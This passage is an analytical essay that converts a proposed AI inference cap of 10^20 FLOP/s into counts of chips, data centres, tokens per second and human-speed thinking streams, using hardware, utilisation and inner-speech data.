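# Converting an inference compute limit into a number of human-speed workers

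## Expressing the limit in chips and data centres

Some proposals for AI governance would limit how fast an AI system may compute during inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Such an inference cap sets a maximum number of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposed a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing that limit by the speed of one chip gives the equivalent number of chips. In a footnote to the essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, he equates 10^18 FLOP/s, the rate above which he would make companies report their models, with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024, and the B200 is from the next generation. The limit is 100 times higher than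 the reporting threshold, so on his figures it equals about 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. He prices 100 B200s at about $5 million, so the chips for a system at the limit would cost about $500 million.

### Why the two chip counts disagree

A B200 is faster than an H100, but not ten times faster when both chips use numbers with the same number of bits. AI chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but the numbers less precise. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

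Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists an H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). At 16 bits it runs at half that speed, about 990 teraFLOP/s, so a thousand H100s provide about 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre's H100 count therefore assumes 16-bit arithmetic. His B200 count assumes 10,000 teraFLOP/s per chip, which a B200 reaches only at 4 bits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists 720,000 teraFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic, or 10,000 per chip, for a rack of 72 GB200s, which are B200 chips sold together with Nvidia's own processors.

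Yet in another footnote of Keep the Future Human Aguirre recommends standardising on 16-bit operations. On that standard 10,000 B200s come to only a quarter of the cap. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, or about 2,500 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, and the cap then allows about 40,000 of them. The same division for each format gives:

| Number format | H100s at the cap | B200s at the cap |
|---|---|---|
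| 16-bit | about 101,000 | about 40,000 |
| 8-bit | about 50,500 | about 20,000 |
| 4-bit | no 4-bit mode | about 10,000 |

The B200 column ranges from about 560 racks of 72 chips at the top to about 140 at the bottom. The range is wider for newer chips because Nvidia has been increasing speed especially at 4 bits. A rack of GB300s, the next version, reaches 1,080,000 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits, so 93 of these racks would use up the cap.

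A law that set the limit at 10^20 FLOP/s without specifying a bit width would therefore leave the permitted number of chips uncertain by a factor of four. It would also treat companies with identical hardware differently. A company running 10,000 B200s at 4 bits would be at the limit, while one running them at 16 bits would have three quarters of its allowance left. Weighting each operation by its bit width removes most of the problem. A 4-bit operation then counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one, and the cap allows roughly 40,000 B200s whatever format the operator picks. Aguirre calls for such conversion factors but doesn't give any.

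The H100-equivalent is the most convenient unit for comparing whole data centres, which mix chips from several makers. Epoch AI computes it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Speed mostly scales with bit width in the same way on every chip, so the ratio is roughly the same at 16 bits. The cap is therefore about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Readers who prefer to count 8-bit operations can double every multiple of the cap given below.

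### Peak speed and delivered speed

All the counts so far use peak compute, the speed on the specification sheet. Chips that generate text deliver a good deal less, largely because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Which speed the cap refers to matters about as much as the number format, and Aguirre's text supports both readings. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he defines the inference rate as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs, which is delivered compute. He then approximates the rate for a model running steadily as the total speed of the cluster, which most readers would take to mean peak compute. His example of how enforcement might work also refers to peak compute, since it applies stricter checks to any fast-interconnected cluster "capable of executing" 10^18 FLOP/s.

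A cap on peak compute is easier to enforce, since an inspector needs only a list of the chips. Delivered compute is closer to what the cap is meant to limit, because idle chips do no work, but someone has to measure it.

The best public estimate of delivered compute at a leading AI company comes from Epoch AI, which made it in autumn 2025 as a step towards counting the "digital workers" that OpenAI could run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, about 44% of its total of 1.1 million, and that they delivered around 10^25 FLOP a day, or about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the cap is read as a limit on delivered compute, it was roughly equal to OpenAI's entire inference output at that time.

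That figure is uncertain. The 480,000 H100-equivalents have a peak of 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits, so the estimate implies a utilisation (delivered compute divided by peak compute) of about 12%. Epoch AI assumed a range of 5% to 30%, which would give 0.5 × 10^20 to 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Epoch AI also assumed that OpenAI ran its models at 4 bits on chips that allow it and at 8 bits elsewhere. Weighting the same output by bit width to convert it to the 16-bit standard reduces it to 0.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s or somewhat less. For autumn 2025, "about one OpenAI" is right to within a factor of about three in either direction.

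The estimate provides a conversion rate for other hardware. If 480,000 H100-equivalents deliver 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, then 100,000 of them, whose combined peak throughput equals the cap, deliver about a quarter of the cap.

### Single data centres

One site had already reached the cap, measured by peak speed, before Aguirre published it. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also lists Colossus at 200,000 chips, with about 300 MW of power, in March 2025, the month of Aguirre's essay. The chips were H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed, so the site was at twice the cap.

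The record for a single site has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's second Memphis site at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 MW in August 2026, eleven times the cap, and projects 1,824,000 for early 2027. One Amazon campus draws more power: Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has New Carlisle in Indiana first in November 2026, at 1,037 MW. But Amazon equipped that campus with its own Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's latest, and Colossus 2 remains the larger of the two in computing speed. (Epoch AI infers many of these power figures from cooling equipment on satellite images. It expects about four in five to lie within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.)

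By the end of May 2026, more than twenty entries in Epoch AI's record exceeded the cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, including an Alibaba site at Zhangbei in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, below the cap at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Horinger would already be over the cap if it counted 8-bit operations.

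Power and money give two further ways to express the limit, useful because outsiders can often see a site's power supply or its budget when they cannot see its chips. Dividing each site's megawatts by its multiple of the cap gives:

- about 210 MW for a system at the cap on Horinger's Huawei chips
- about 150 MW on the H100s and H200s of Colossus in early 2025
- about 85 MW on the B200s and B300s of Colossus 2

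The last figure makes the cap harder to enforce. Epoch AI tracks data centres in the United States from roughly 100 MW upwards, and it warns that smaller sites are harder to find. A site with current Nvidia chips could reach the cap and still be too small for Epoch's survey, which is the most thorough public one. Aguirre concedes that as chips improve, his rules would catch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips, though he does not anticipate how quickly this would happen. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion, including buildings and power equipment, or about $3.2 billion for each multiple of the cap. That is about six times what Aguirre's footnote suggests, but the footnote covers only chips and rates them at 4-bit precision.

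### Company fleets and the world total

A company's whole fleet is larger than any one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI has the largest, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million. OpenAI's 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million and DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so the order of the top two is very uncertain. DeepMind is also only part of Google, which rents out many of its chips and uses others for advertising and search. Epoch AI's documentation estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents in total, of which 3.4 million were operating.

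Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holding at roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Separately, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips by the end of 2025, and that these made up about 40% of world supply. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, those chips amount to 8.6 million H100-equivalents, which implies a similar world total of 21 or 22 million.

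The table's peak column counts 16-bit operations. The delivered column shows what each stock of hardware would produce if all of it were running and used only for inference. It applies the autumn 2025 rate (a quarter of the cap for every 100,000 H100-equivalents) and counts operations at the precision the chips use, which is mostly 8-bit.

| Hardware | Date | H100-equivalents | Peak compute, multiples of the cap | Delivered compute, multiples of the cap |
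|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | November 2026 | 81,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Colossus | March 2025 | 200,000 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Colossus 2 | August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 11 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI, inference only | autumn 2025 | 480,000 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI, inference only | end of 2025 | about 870,000 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI, whole fleet | end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 17 | 4.2 |
| Google DeepMind | end of 2025 | 1,583,000 | 16 | 3.8 |
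| Anthropic | end of 2025 | 1,190,000 | 12 | 2.9 |
| Google, all running chips | end of 2025 | 3,420,000 | 34 | 8 |
| World, chips sold | end of 2025 | about 20,000,000 | 200 | 48 |

The decimals in the delivered column overstate its precision. Utilisation could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, so the true values could be anywhere from less than half to two and a half times those shown.

The second OpenAI row updates the autumn estimate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and half of the year-end fleet is about 870,000 H100-equivalents. On that basis, OpenAI's inference output rose from about one cap to about two within a few months. Some of the increase may come from a change in Epoch AI's method, since the newer estimate starts from the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed.

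Fleets have kept growing. OpenAI's grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. At the end of 2023, about fourteen months before Aguirre proposed the cap, OpenAI's whole fleet running at peak would already have matched it. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its fleet only tripled, it would reach about fifty times the cap by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that world computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year, which would take the world total from 200 times the cap to nearly 700 times during 2026. Both end-2026 figures are extrapolations, because Epoch AI's latest published estimates of whole fleets are for the end of 2025.

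The multiples in the table give the number of systems at the cap that the hardware could run side by side. By peak compute, that was about seventeen for OpenAI and about 200 for the world at the end of 2025. This does not mean OpenAI is seventeen times over the limit, because Aguirre's cap applies to an AI system, and OpenAI's chips are spread across many data centres. About half of them do research, and the rest answer around a billion people in separate conversations. Aguirre defines the inference rate by which computations could have changed a given output, and one user's conversation ordinarily has no effect on another's. Under a strict reading of that definition, most of the fleet would split into a great many small systems. His shortcut instead uses the total speed of the cluster, so everything on one cluster counts together, and several of OpenAI's sites would individually be over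 the cap.

### Where 10^20 may come from

Besides the inference cap, Aguirre proposes a training cap, which limits the total number of operations a developer may use to train a model. He describes both caps as starting values that can be adjusted later, and defends them as a hard backstop on capability. He may have chosen this pair because together they imply a training run of normal length for a large model. A cluster running at a peak speed equal to the inference cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the training cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days.

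This origin for the number is an inference, though a fairly safe one. His proposed reporting thresholds, 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s, have exactly the same ratio, and for those he says that the training figure corresponds to the cluster computing for several months. The four-month figure also assumes that training runs at full peak speed. At 40% of peak, the same run would take about nine and a half months.

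If this deduction is right, the inference cap in effect corresponds to a cluster size. A company with just enough hardware to train the largest legal model could use all of it to run that model and still comply. The cap would restrict only companies with more hardware than that in one system. By 2026 several had far more. Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP in under eleven days at its peak 16-bit speed, or in 26 days at 40% of that speed.

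An earlier American policy used the same number. Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order was more exact than Aguirre on some of the points above, since it specified peak speed and counted only machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. It was less exact about number format, covering "integer or floating-point operations" without giving a bit width, so about 50,500 H100s would have reached the threshold by the 8-bit count.

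Aguirre refers to the order in his essay and may have taken the 10^20 figure from it. But the order asked only for a report, and its threshold for training runs was 10^26 operations, a tenth of his cap. A cluster at the order's limit would have reached that threshold in under twelve days, compared with four months for a cluster at Aguirre's limit to reach his cap. This difference favours the view that he fitted his two caps to each other, wherever the 10^20 figure came from.

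## Working out the compute cost of one token

Converting a compute limit into a number of AI workers starts with tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. The number of tokens per second that a limit allows is the limit in FLOP/s divided by the FLOP the model uses per token. A model's parameters are its internal numbers, and the active ones are those it uses to produce a given token. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter when texts are short, and more when they are long. Chips run below their peak speed, by an amount that depends on text length, model design and the number of users sharing the chips.

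### Two operations per active parameter

To process a token, a language model multiplies each active parameter by a number that represents the text, then adds the result to a running total. One multiplication and one addition make 2 FLOP per active parameter. The other steps take little enough compute to ignore, except for attention, which takes more compute as the text gets longer.

In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is dense and has 405 billion parameters, so each token takes 810 billion FLOP.

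Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) counts their active parameters by adding the shared parameters to the expert parameters divided by a sparsity factor, which is the total number of experts divided by the number in use. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so each token takes 64 billion FLOP. Kimi K2.6 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but does about a thirteenth of the arithmetic per token.

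Companies with closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders infer them. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, or uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) chose DeepSeek V3 as the open model closest to GPT-4o and GPT-5 in approximate active and total parameter counts. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and uses 74 billion FLOP per token, a little below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. These estimates for GPT-5 therefore differ by a factor of up to about eight.

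Prices allow a rough estimate of the compute newer models use per token. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin while Moonshot sells close to cost, and concludes that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. On those guesses, GPT-5.5 costs 3.75 times as much per token to run. If running costs rose in proportion to active parameters, it would have about 120 billion of them and use 240 billion FLOP per token. If OpenAI earned no margin, it would use 480 billion FLOP per token. The method is crude because the price of a token also depends on memory use and on how fast the company serves it.

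| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 64 billion |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 74 billion |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | unpublished | 50–300 billion | 100–600 billion |
| GPT-5.5 (inferred from price) | unpublished | 120–240 billion | 240–480 billion |

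### What long contexts add

Attention is the step in which a model compares the current token with every earlier token in its context, meaning the prompt and everything written so far. The cost per token therefore rises with the length of the context. For a standard model, Erdil gives the extra cost as:

extra FLOP per token = 4 × layers × attention width × context length

The layers are the successive stages of the model, and the attention width is the number of values each layer uses to compare a token with earlier ones. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so each token of context adds about 2.6 million FLOP. Its weights require 139 billion FLOP per token. With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds 2% to that. At about 53,000 tokens it doubles the compute per token, and at 128,000 tokens it adds 336 billion FLOP, bringing the total to 3.4 times the 2-FLOP rule's estimate.

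The context length at which attention starts to matter depends on the model's design. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3 use multi-head latent attention, which compresses the stored record of earlier tokens but needs three or four times as much arithmetic for each comparison when the model is writing. Erdil finds that attention often becomes the main source of arithmetic in such models at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens, so a token can take double the compute given by the 2-FLOP figure, or more. Developers are trying to reduce this. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines two kinds of compressed attention to process long contexts more efficiently.

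An estimate of AI labour has to treat long contexts as normal. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs the public AI chip benchmark InferenceX, built a test from real sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median input in that test is 140,000 tokens, according to the firm's *InferenceX Articles*.

### Why chips fall short of the arithmetic

In theory, one H100 could produce about 31,000 Kimi K2.6 tokens per second, which is its peak 8-bit speed divided by 64 billion FLOP per token. No operator gets close to that, mainly because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory before multiplying by them.

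The essay *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates the timing for Llama 3 70B on two H100s at 8 bits. The weights take up 69 GB, and the two chips together read 6.7 TB per second from memory, so reading all the weights once takes about 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.035 milliseconds, so if the chips served a single user, their arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

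Reading a prompt avoids this problem because the whole prompt is available at the start. The chips can process all its tokens in one pass, using each weight many times after fetching it once. On H100s at 8 bits, arithmetic becomes the limit once a pass contains about 295 tokens. A prompt of 1,024 tokens, well past that point, takes about 37 milliseconds. Writing an answer of the same length takes more than ten seconds, because each new token depends on the one before it and needs its own pass through the weights.

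### How batching raises throughput

Operators recover much of the idle arithmetic by batching, which means writing for many users at once. With 64 users, each pass works as follows:

1. The server takes the latest token from each of the 64 conversations.
2. It fetches the weights from memory once and uses each weight for all 64 tokens.
3. It also fetches each conversation's cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that attention needs. Users with different conversations can't share this.
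4. It adds one new token to every conversation and starts the next pass.

The table applies the essay's figures to different numbers of users, each with about 1,500 tokens of context. It shows the theoretical limits for generating tokens on two H100s and leaves out the time for processing prompts.

| Users at once | Time per pass | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak arithmetic |
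|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 ms | 96 | 96 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 10.9 ms | 91 | 1,460 | 5% |
| 64 | 12.7 ms | 78 | 5,020 | 18% |
| 256 | 20.0 ms | 50 | 12,800 | 45% |

Going from one user to 64 multiplies total output by 52 and slows each user by less than a fifth. Beyond that, reading the caches slows each user more. At 256 users, it takes almost as long as reading the weights, and each user gets about half the speed of a single user. Most real systems reach 20% to 50% of such limits, which would put the 64-user row at roughly 4% to 9% of peak.

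Long contexts make batching much less effective. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. At a context of 100,000 tokens, its cache takes up 36 GB per user, while its weights take up 244 GB. With more than about seven users, the server therefore spends longer reading caches than weights, and adding more users saves little.

Longer prompts also reduce the output of a whole fleet. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, they could produce 20 billion tokens per second, or about 5,900 per chip. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, they could produce 500 million, or about 150 per chip. That fortyfold drop probably overstates the effect for coding agents, because Epoch AI modelled every request as a single turn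 with the whole prompt processed from scratch, whereas an agent resends almost the same context at each step. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis collected, a server with an ideal cache could reuse 99.2% of the median input, leaving only about 1,100 new tokens to process, though it would still have to fetch the cache for every token it generated.

### The price of speed

An operator can also make each user's stream faster by serving fewer users or by spreading the model over more chips. Erdil's model calculates the fastest speed available at each cost per token. It accounts for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and communication between chips, and tries different batch sizes and numbers of chips. Communication is the main obstacle at short contexts. The chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes some time however little data it carries, so adding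 chips beyond a certain number slows generation.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the model predicts that a provider would typically run eight H100s for 58 users, each receiving 61 tokens per second. The highest predicted speed is 122 tokens per second, with 48 H100s serving a single user. Doubling the speed therefore takes about 350 times as much hardware per user.

Measurements show the same pattern, though less extreme. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026, raising the speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user, cut throughput about thirtyfold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per chip. Anyone who converts a compute cap into a number of workers therefore has to fix the speed of each worker before choosing a throughput figure.

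### Estimates of utilisation

Epoch AI bases its utilisation range of 5% to 30% for OpenAI partly on its own estimates for two open models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B's utilisation is about 17% when it generates text and 50% or more when it reads a prompt. Both sources date from 2025 and can be checked against newer results.

SemiAnalysis measured a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip for Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6, on a 72-chip rack at 4-bit precision. The requests had 8,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. The figure almost certainly counts both prompt and output tokens, because generating that many output tokens and processing their prompts would need about 70% of a GB200's peak compute. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark, 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips (the type in a GB300) ran DeepSeek-R1 at 2.49 million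 tokens per second, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. They reached 1.56 million in a second test that imitates live traffic.

Utilisation is each throughput multiplied by the FLOP per token and divided by the peak speed of the chips. The table leaves out attention compute and assumes that the MLPerf chips ran at 4-bit precision and that MLPerf counts only output tokens.

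| Case | Tokens counted | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, Erdil's model | output | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 on H100s, Erdil's model | output | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 on GB300s, measured | output | 3–4% |
| Kimi K2.5 on a 72-chip rack, measured | prompt and output | 5–8% |
| Kimi K2.6 on GB200s, Epoch AI's model | prompt and output | 32% |
| Kimi K2.6 on GB200s, Epoch AI's model | output | 4% |

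The mixture-of-experts models use little of the hardware's arithmetic capacity when only output tokens are counted. Together, the tokens in a large batch use nearly all the experts, so the server has to fetch nearly all the model's weights, even though each token uses only a small part of them. For Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, a pass would need roughly 10,000 tokens before arithmetic became the limit, compared with 295 for Llama 3 70B on H100s. Operators use some of the idle arithmetic capacity to process new prompts while the model generates output.

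The last two rows describe the same rack doing the same work. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of peak memory bandwidth. This gives 400,000 output tokens per second for the rack, about four times the best rate SemiAnalysis measured. Epoch AI notes that the largest tests in its data used far fewer chips than a full rack, so its estimate is an extrapolation and could well be too high.

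For current models, 5% to 30% is a reasonable range for utilisation if the estimate counts every token the chips process. If it counts only the tokens the model writes, 2% to 5% is closer. Using a utilisation figure that includes prompts, then treating all the resulting tokens as output, overstates the number of workers. If prompts are eight times as long as answers, the result is nine times too high.

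### Peak or delivered

Aguirre leaves open whether his cap limits peak or delivered compute, so anyone making the estimate has to choose between two formulas:

- for a cap on delivered compute: tokens per second = cap ÷ FLOP per token
- for a cap on peak compute: tokens per second = cap × utilisation ÷ FLOP per token

At 30% utilisation, the first formula gives about three times as many tokens, and so three times as many workers, as the second. At 5%, it gives 20 times as many of each. The choice of formula can matter more than anything an estimator knows about the model, so an estimate is hard to use if readers can't tell which formula produced it.

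A cap on delivered compute also makes the exact FLOP per token more important, because all the arithmetic counts against the limit, including attention, the reading of prompts and the checking of rejected guesses in speculative decoding. Most large providers probably use this technique, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that it raises throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2, but the large model also does the arithmetic for proposals it rejects. If it checks four at a time and accepts each with a probability of 80%, Erdil's formula gives an average of 2.95 usable tokens per pass, and each one takes about a third more compute than the 2-FLOP rule implies. Weighting operations by bit width would have the opposite effect, cutting the count for a Kimi K2.6 token at 4 bits from 64 billion FLOP to 16 billion.

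A cap on peak compute has a different weakness, which is that it loosens as hardware improves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have better memory and faster links per rated FLOP/s. At those rates, a fixed amount of peak compute would yield about 1.8 times as many agent tokens each year, even with the same models.

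### Signs of a bad estimate

The most common error is to use total parameters instead of active ones. For Kimi K2.6, that gives 2 trillion FLOP per token instead of 64 billion and makes the permitted workforce 31 times too small. Total parameters matter for memory, but utilisation already accounts for that. Unit errors can be larger. Some estimates use 560 TFLOP per token for GPT-4, which is a thousand times too high.

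Another error is to count a whole serving cluster as the hardware needed for one running copy. In Erdil's model, a group of 100 H100s running GPT-4 serves 213 users at once, so each user's stream takes up less than half a chip.

Some servers do handle only one user at a time, though, which takes a lot of hardware per user. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, software that uses a server with eight B200s to generate text for a single user. TileRT ran GLM-5, a model with about 42 billion active parameters, at 340 tokens per second, nearly twice the previous record in the benchmark. At that speed, the eight chips use about 0.07% of their peak 8-bit arithmetic. The 40,000 or so B200s that fit under the cap at 16 bits could serve at most 5,000 such users.

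## Choosing a human speed in tokens per second

A human-speed stream is one running copy of a model that produces tokens about as fast as a person thinks in words. The number of these streams is the tokens per second that a cap allows divided by the speed of one person. Estimators commonly set that speed at 7 to 10 tokens per second, and using 7 instead of 10 raises the count by only about 40%.

This step can introduce a much larger error. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), an earlier version of *Keep the Future Human*, gave the compute for one human-speed thinker directly, as 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. One of the numbers behind that range came from a leaked document with a unit error. Correcting the error raises the number of streams under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s from at most 100,000 to about 25 million.

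### Speaking, typing and reading

Speech and typing are easy to time. People speak at about 150 words per minute, according to *New meaning to "thinking on your feet"*, an infographic from the technology company Entefy. Smithsonian Magazine gives 120 words per minute for advanced typists. A token is about three quarters of a word, so these speeds equal 3.3 and 2.7 tokens per second.

Silent reading is faster. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, put the average at about 250 words per minute and the fastest readers at about 1,000. To work out how quickly a chatbot has to write to keep up with its user, they converted these speeds to 8.33 and 33.33 tokens per second, using two tokens per word. At the usual ratio, the speeds are 5.6 and 22 tokens per second. Their higher ratio raises the result by half, so it is safer to compare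 human speeds in words and convert them all at the same ratio.

None of these activities is a good measure of thinking speed. Mouths and fingers limit how fast people speak and type, and Epoch AI rejects both measures because people think much more than they say or write. Reading is more like how a model processes a prompt than how it writes an answer.

### How fast people think in words

Epoch AI uses a thinking speed of around 380 words per minute, or 8.4 tokens per second. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to 182,400 words or about 243,000 tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 240,000. Epoch AI doesn't name a study for the 380 figure, and experiments on inner speech (the silent voice in which many people think) give very different speeds depending on what the experimenter counts.

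The highest figure comes from *The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990). Korba gave people verbal problems to solve silently while electrodes recorded their speech muscle activity. Afterwards, the participants reported the clipped inner speech they had used for each problem, then expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved it. Korba put the rate of inner speech at the equivalent of more than 4,000 words per minute, or 89 tokens per second.

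Korba's figure of 4,000 words per minute is based on how many words people need to explain a thought they had in a few fragments, so it depends on how accurately they remember the thought and how fully they explain it. Nobody hears 67 words a second in their head, but Entefy repeats the figure as the literal speed of inner speech, 27 times that of talking.

*The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016) counted only complete sentences. The researchers asked 20 adults to say the first thing that came to mind, sometimes aloud and sometimes silently, and to time themselves. Silent sentences were slightly faster, which the researchers attributed to the time it takes to move the tongue and lips. They cautioned that self-timing needs to be checked against physical measurements. If the participants talked aloud at a normal speed,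 their silent sentences averaged a little over 150 words per minute.

Epoch AI's 380 words per minute is about two and a half times the speed of speech and a tenth of Korba's figure. It is plausible for someone who thinks in words but skips many of them, though neither experiment supports it directly. Aguirre says that keeping up with human thought takes 7 tokens per second, which is 315 words per minute. The researchers Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden use 10 tokens per second, or 450 words per minute, in similar estimates.

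| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Tokens per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 2.7 | 77,000 |
| Speaking | 150 | 3.3 | 96,000 |
| Silent reading, average | 250 | 5.6 | 160,000 |
| Thinking, Aguirre's figure | 315 | 7 | 202,000 |
| Thinking, Epoch AI's figure | 380 | 8.4 | 243,000 |
| Thinking, Davidson's and Finnveden's figure | 450 | 10 | 288,000 |
| Silent reading, fastest | 1,000 | 22 | 640,000 |
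| Inner speech expanded into full statements, Korba | 4,000 | 89 | 2.6 million |

The number of streams is inversely proportional to the speed. Hardware that produces 100 million tokens per second runs 30 million streams at the speed of speech, 14 million at Aguirre's speed, 12 million at Epoch AI's, 10 million at Davidson's and Finnveden's, and about 1.1 million at Korba's. Any of the three middle speeds is suitable for estimating AI labour, as long as the estimator states which one it is.

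### Thinking without words

Much human thinking involves no words. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which 30 people reported what was in their minds whenever a beep sounded, ten times a day for three days. On average they reported inner speech at 23% of the beeps, though some never reported it and others reported it at 75% of them.

Adults also differ in how much inner speech they have, from almost constant to none. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and judging whether words rhymed. But people with no inner voice still think, so a count of silent words can't measure how much thinking they do.

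This could push an estimate in either direction. If the estimator counts only the words that pass through someone's head, a working day contains far fewer than 240,000 tokens, and the same AI output equals more people. (Multiplying 240,000 by 23% would be wrong because, as The Psychologist points out, the share of beeps is not the share of time.) If a model has to write out in tokens what a person does by picturing something, a human day equals more than 240,000 tokens, and the same output equals fewer people. For example, an engineer may see at once that a part won't fit, while a model might need a page of text to reach the same conclusion.

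Words are an incomplete record of a model's processing too, since a large model does hundreds of billions of operations for each token. Equal token speeds therefore don't imply equal amounts of thinking. The human-speed stream is still a convenient unit for counting AI output, and the objection applies mainly to treating each stream as a person.

Human speed can also be measured in bits per second, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. According to Caltech, Zheng and Meister analysed published data on activities such as reading, writing, playing video games and solving Rubik's Cubes, and calculated that people think at about 10 bits per second. The advanced typists above, who type 120 words per minute, also produce about 10 bits per second, or 5 bits per word. At 5 bits per word, 380 words per minute would be about 32 bits per second, roughly three times the rate that Zheng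 and Meister calculated.

Using the limit based on information in human behaviour as the human speed would mean about 2.7 tokens per second, which gives three times as many streams as Epoch AI's figure. However, because the method only measures the information in what people do, it misses any thinking that never affects their behaviour during the task.

### Streams and working days

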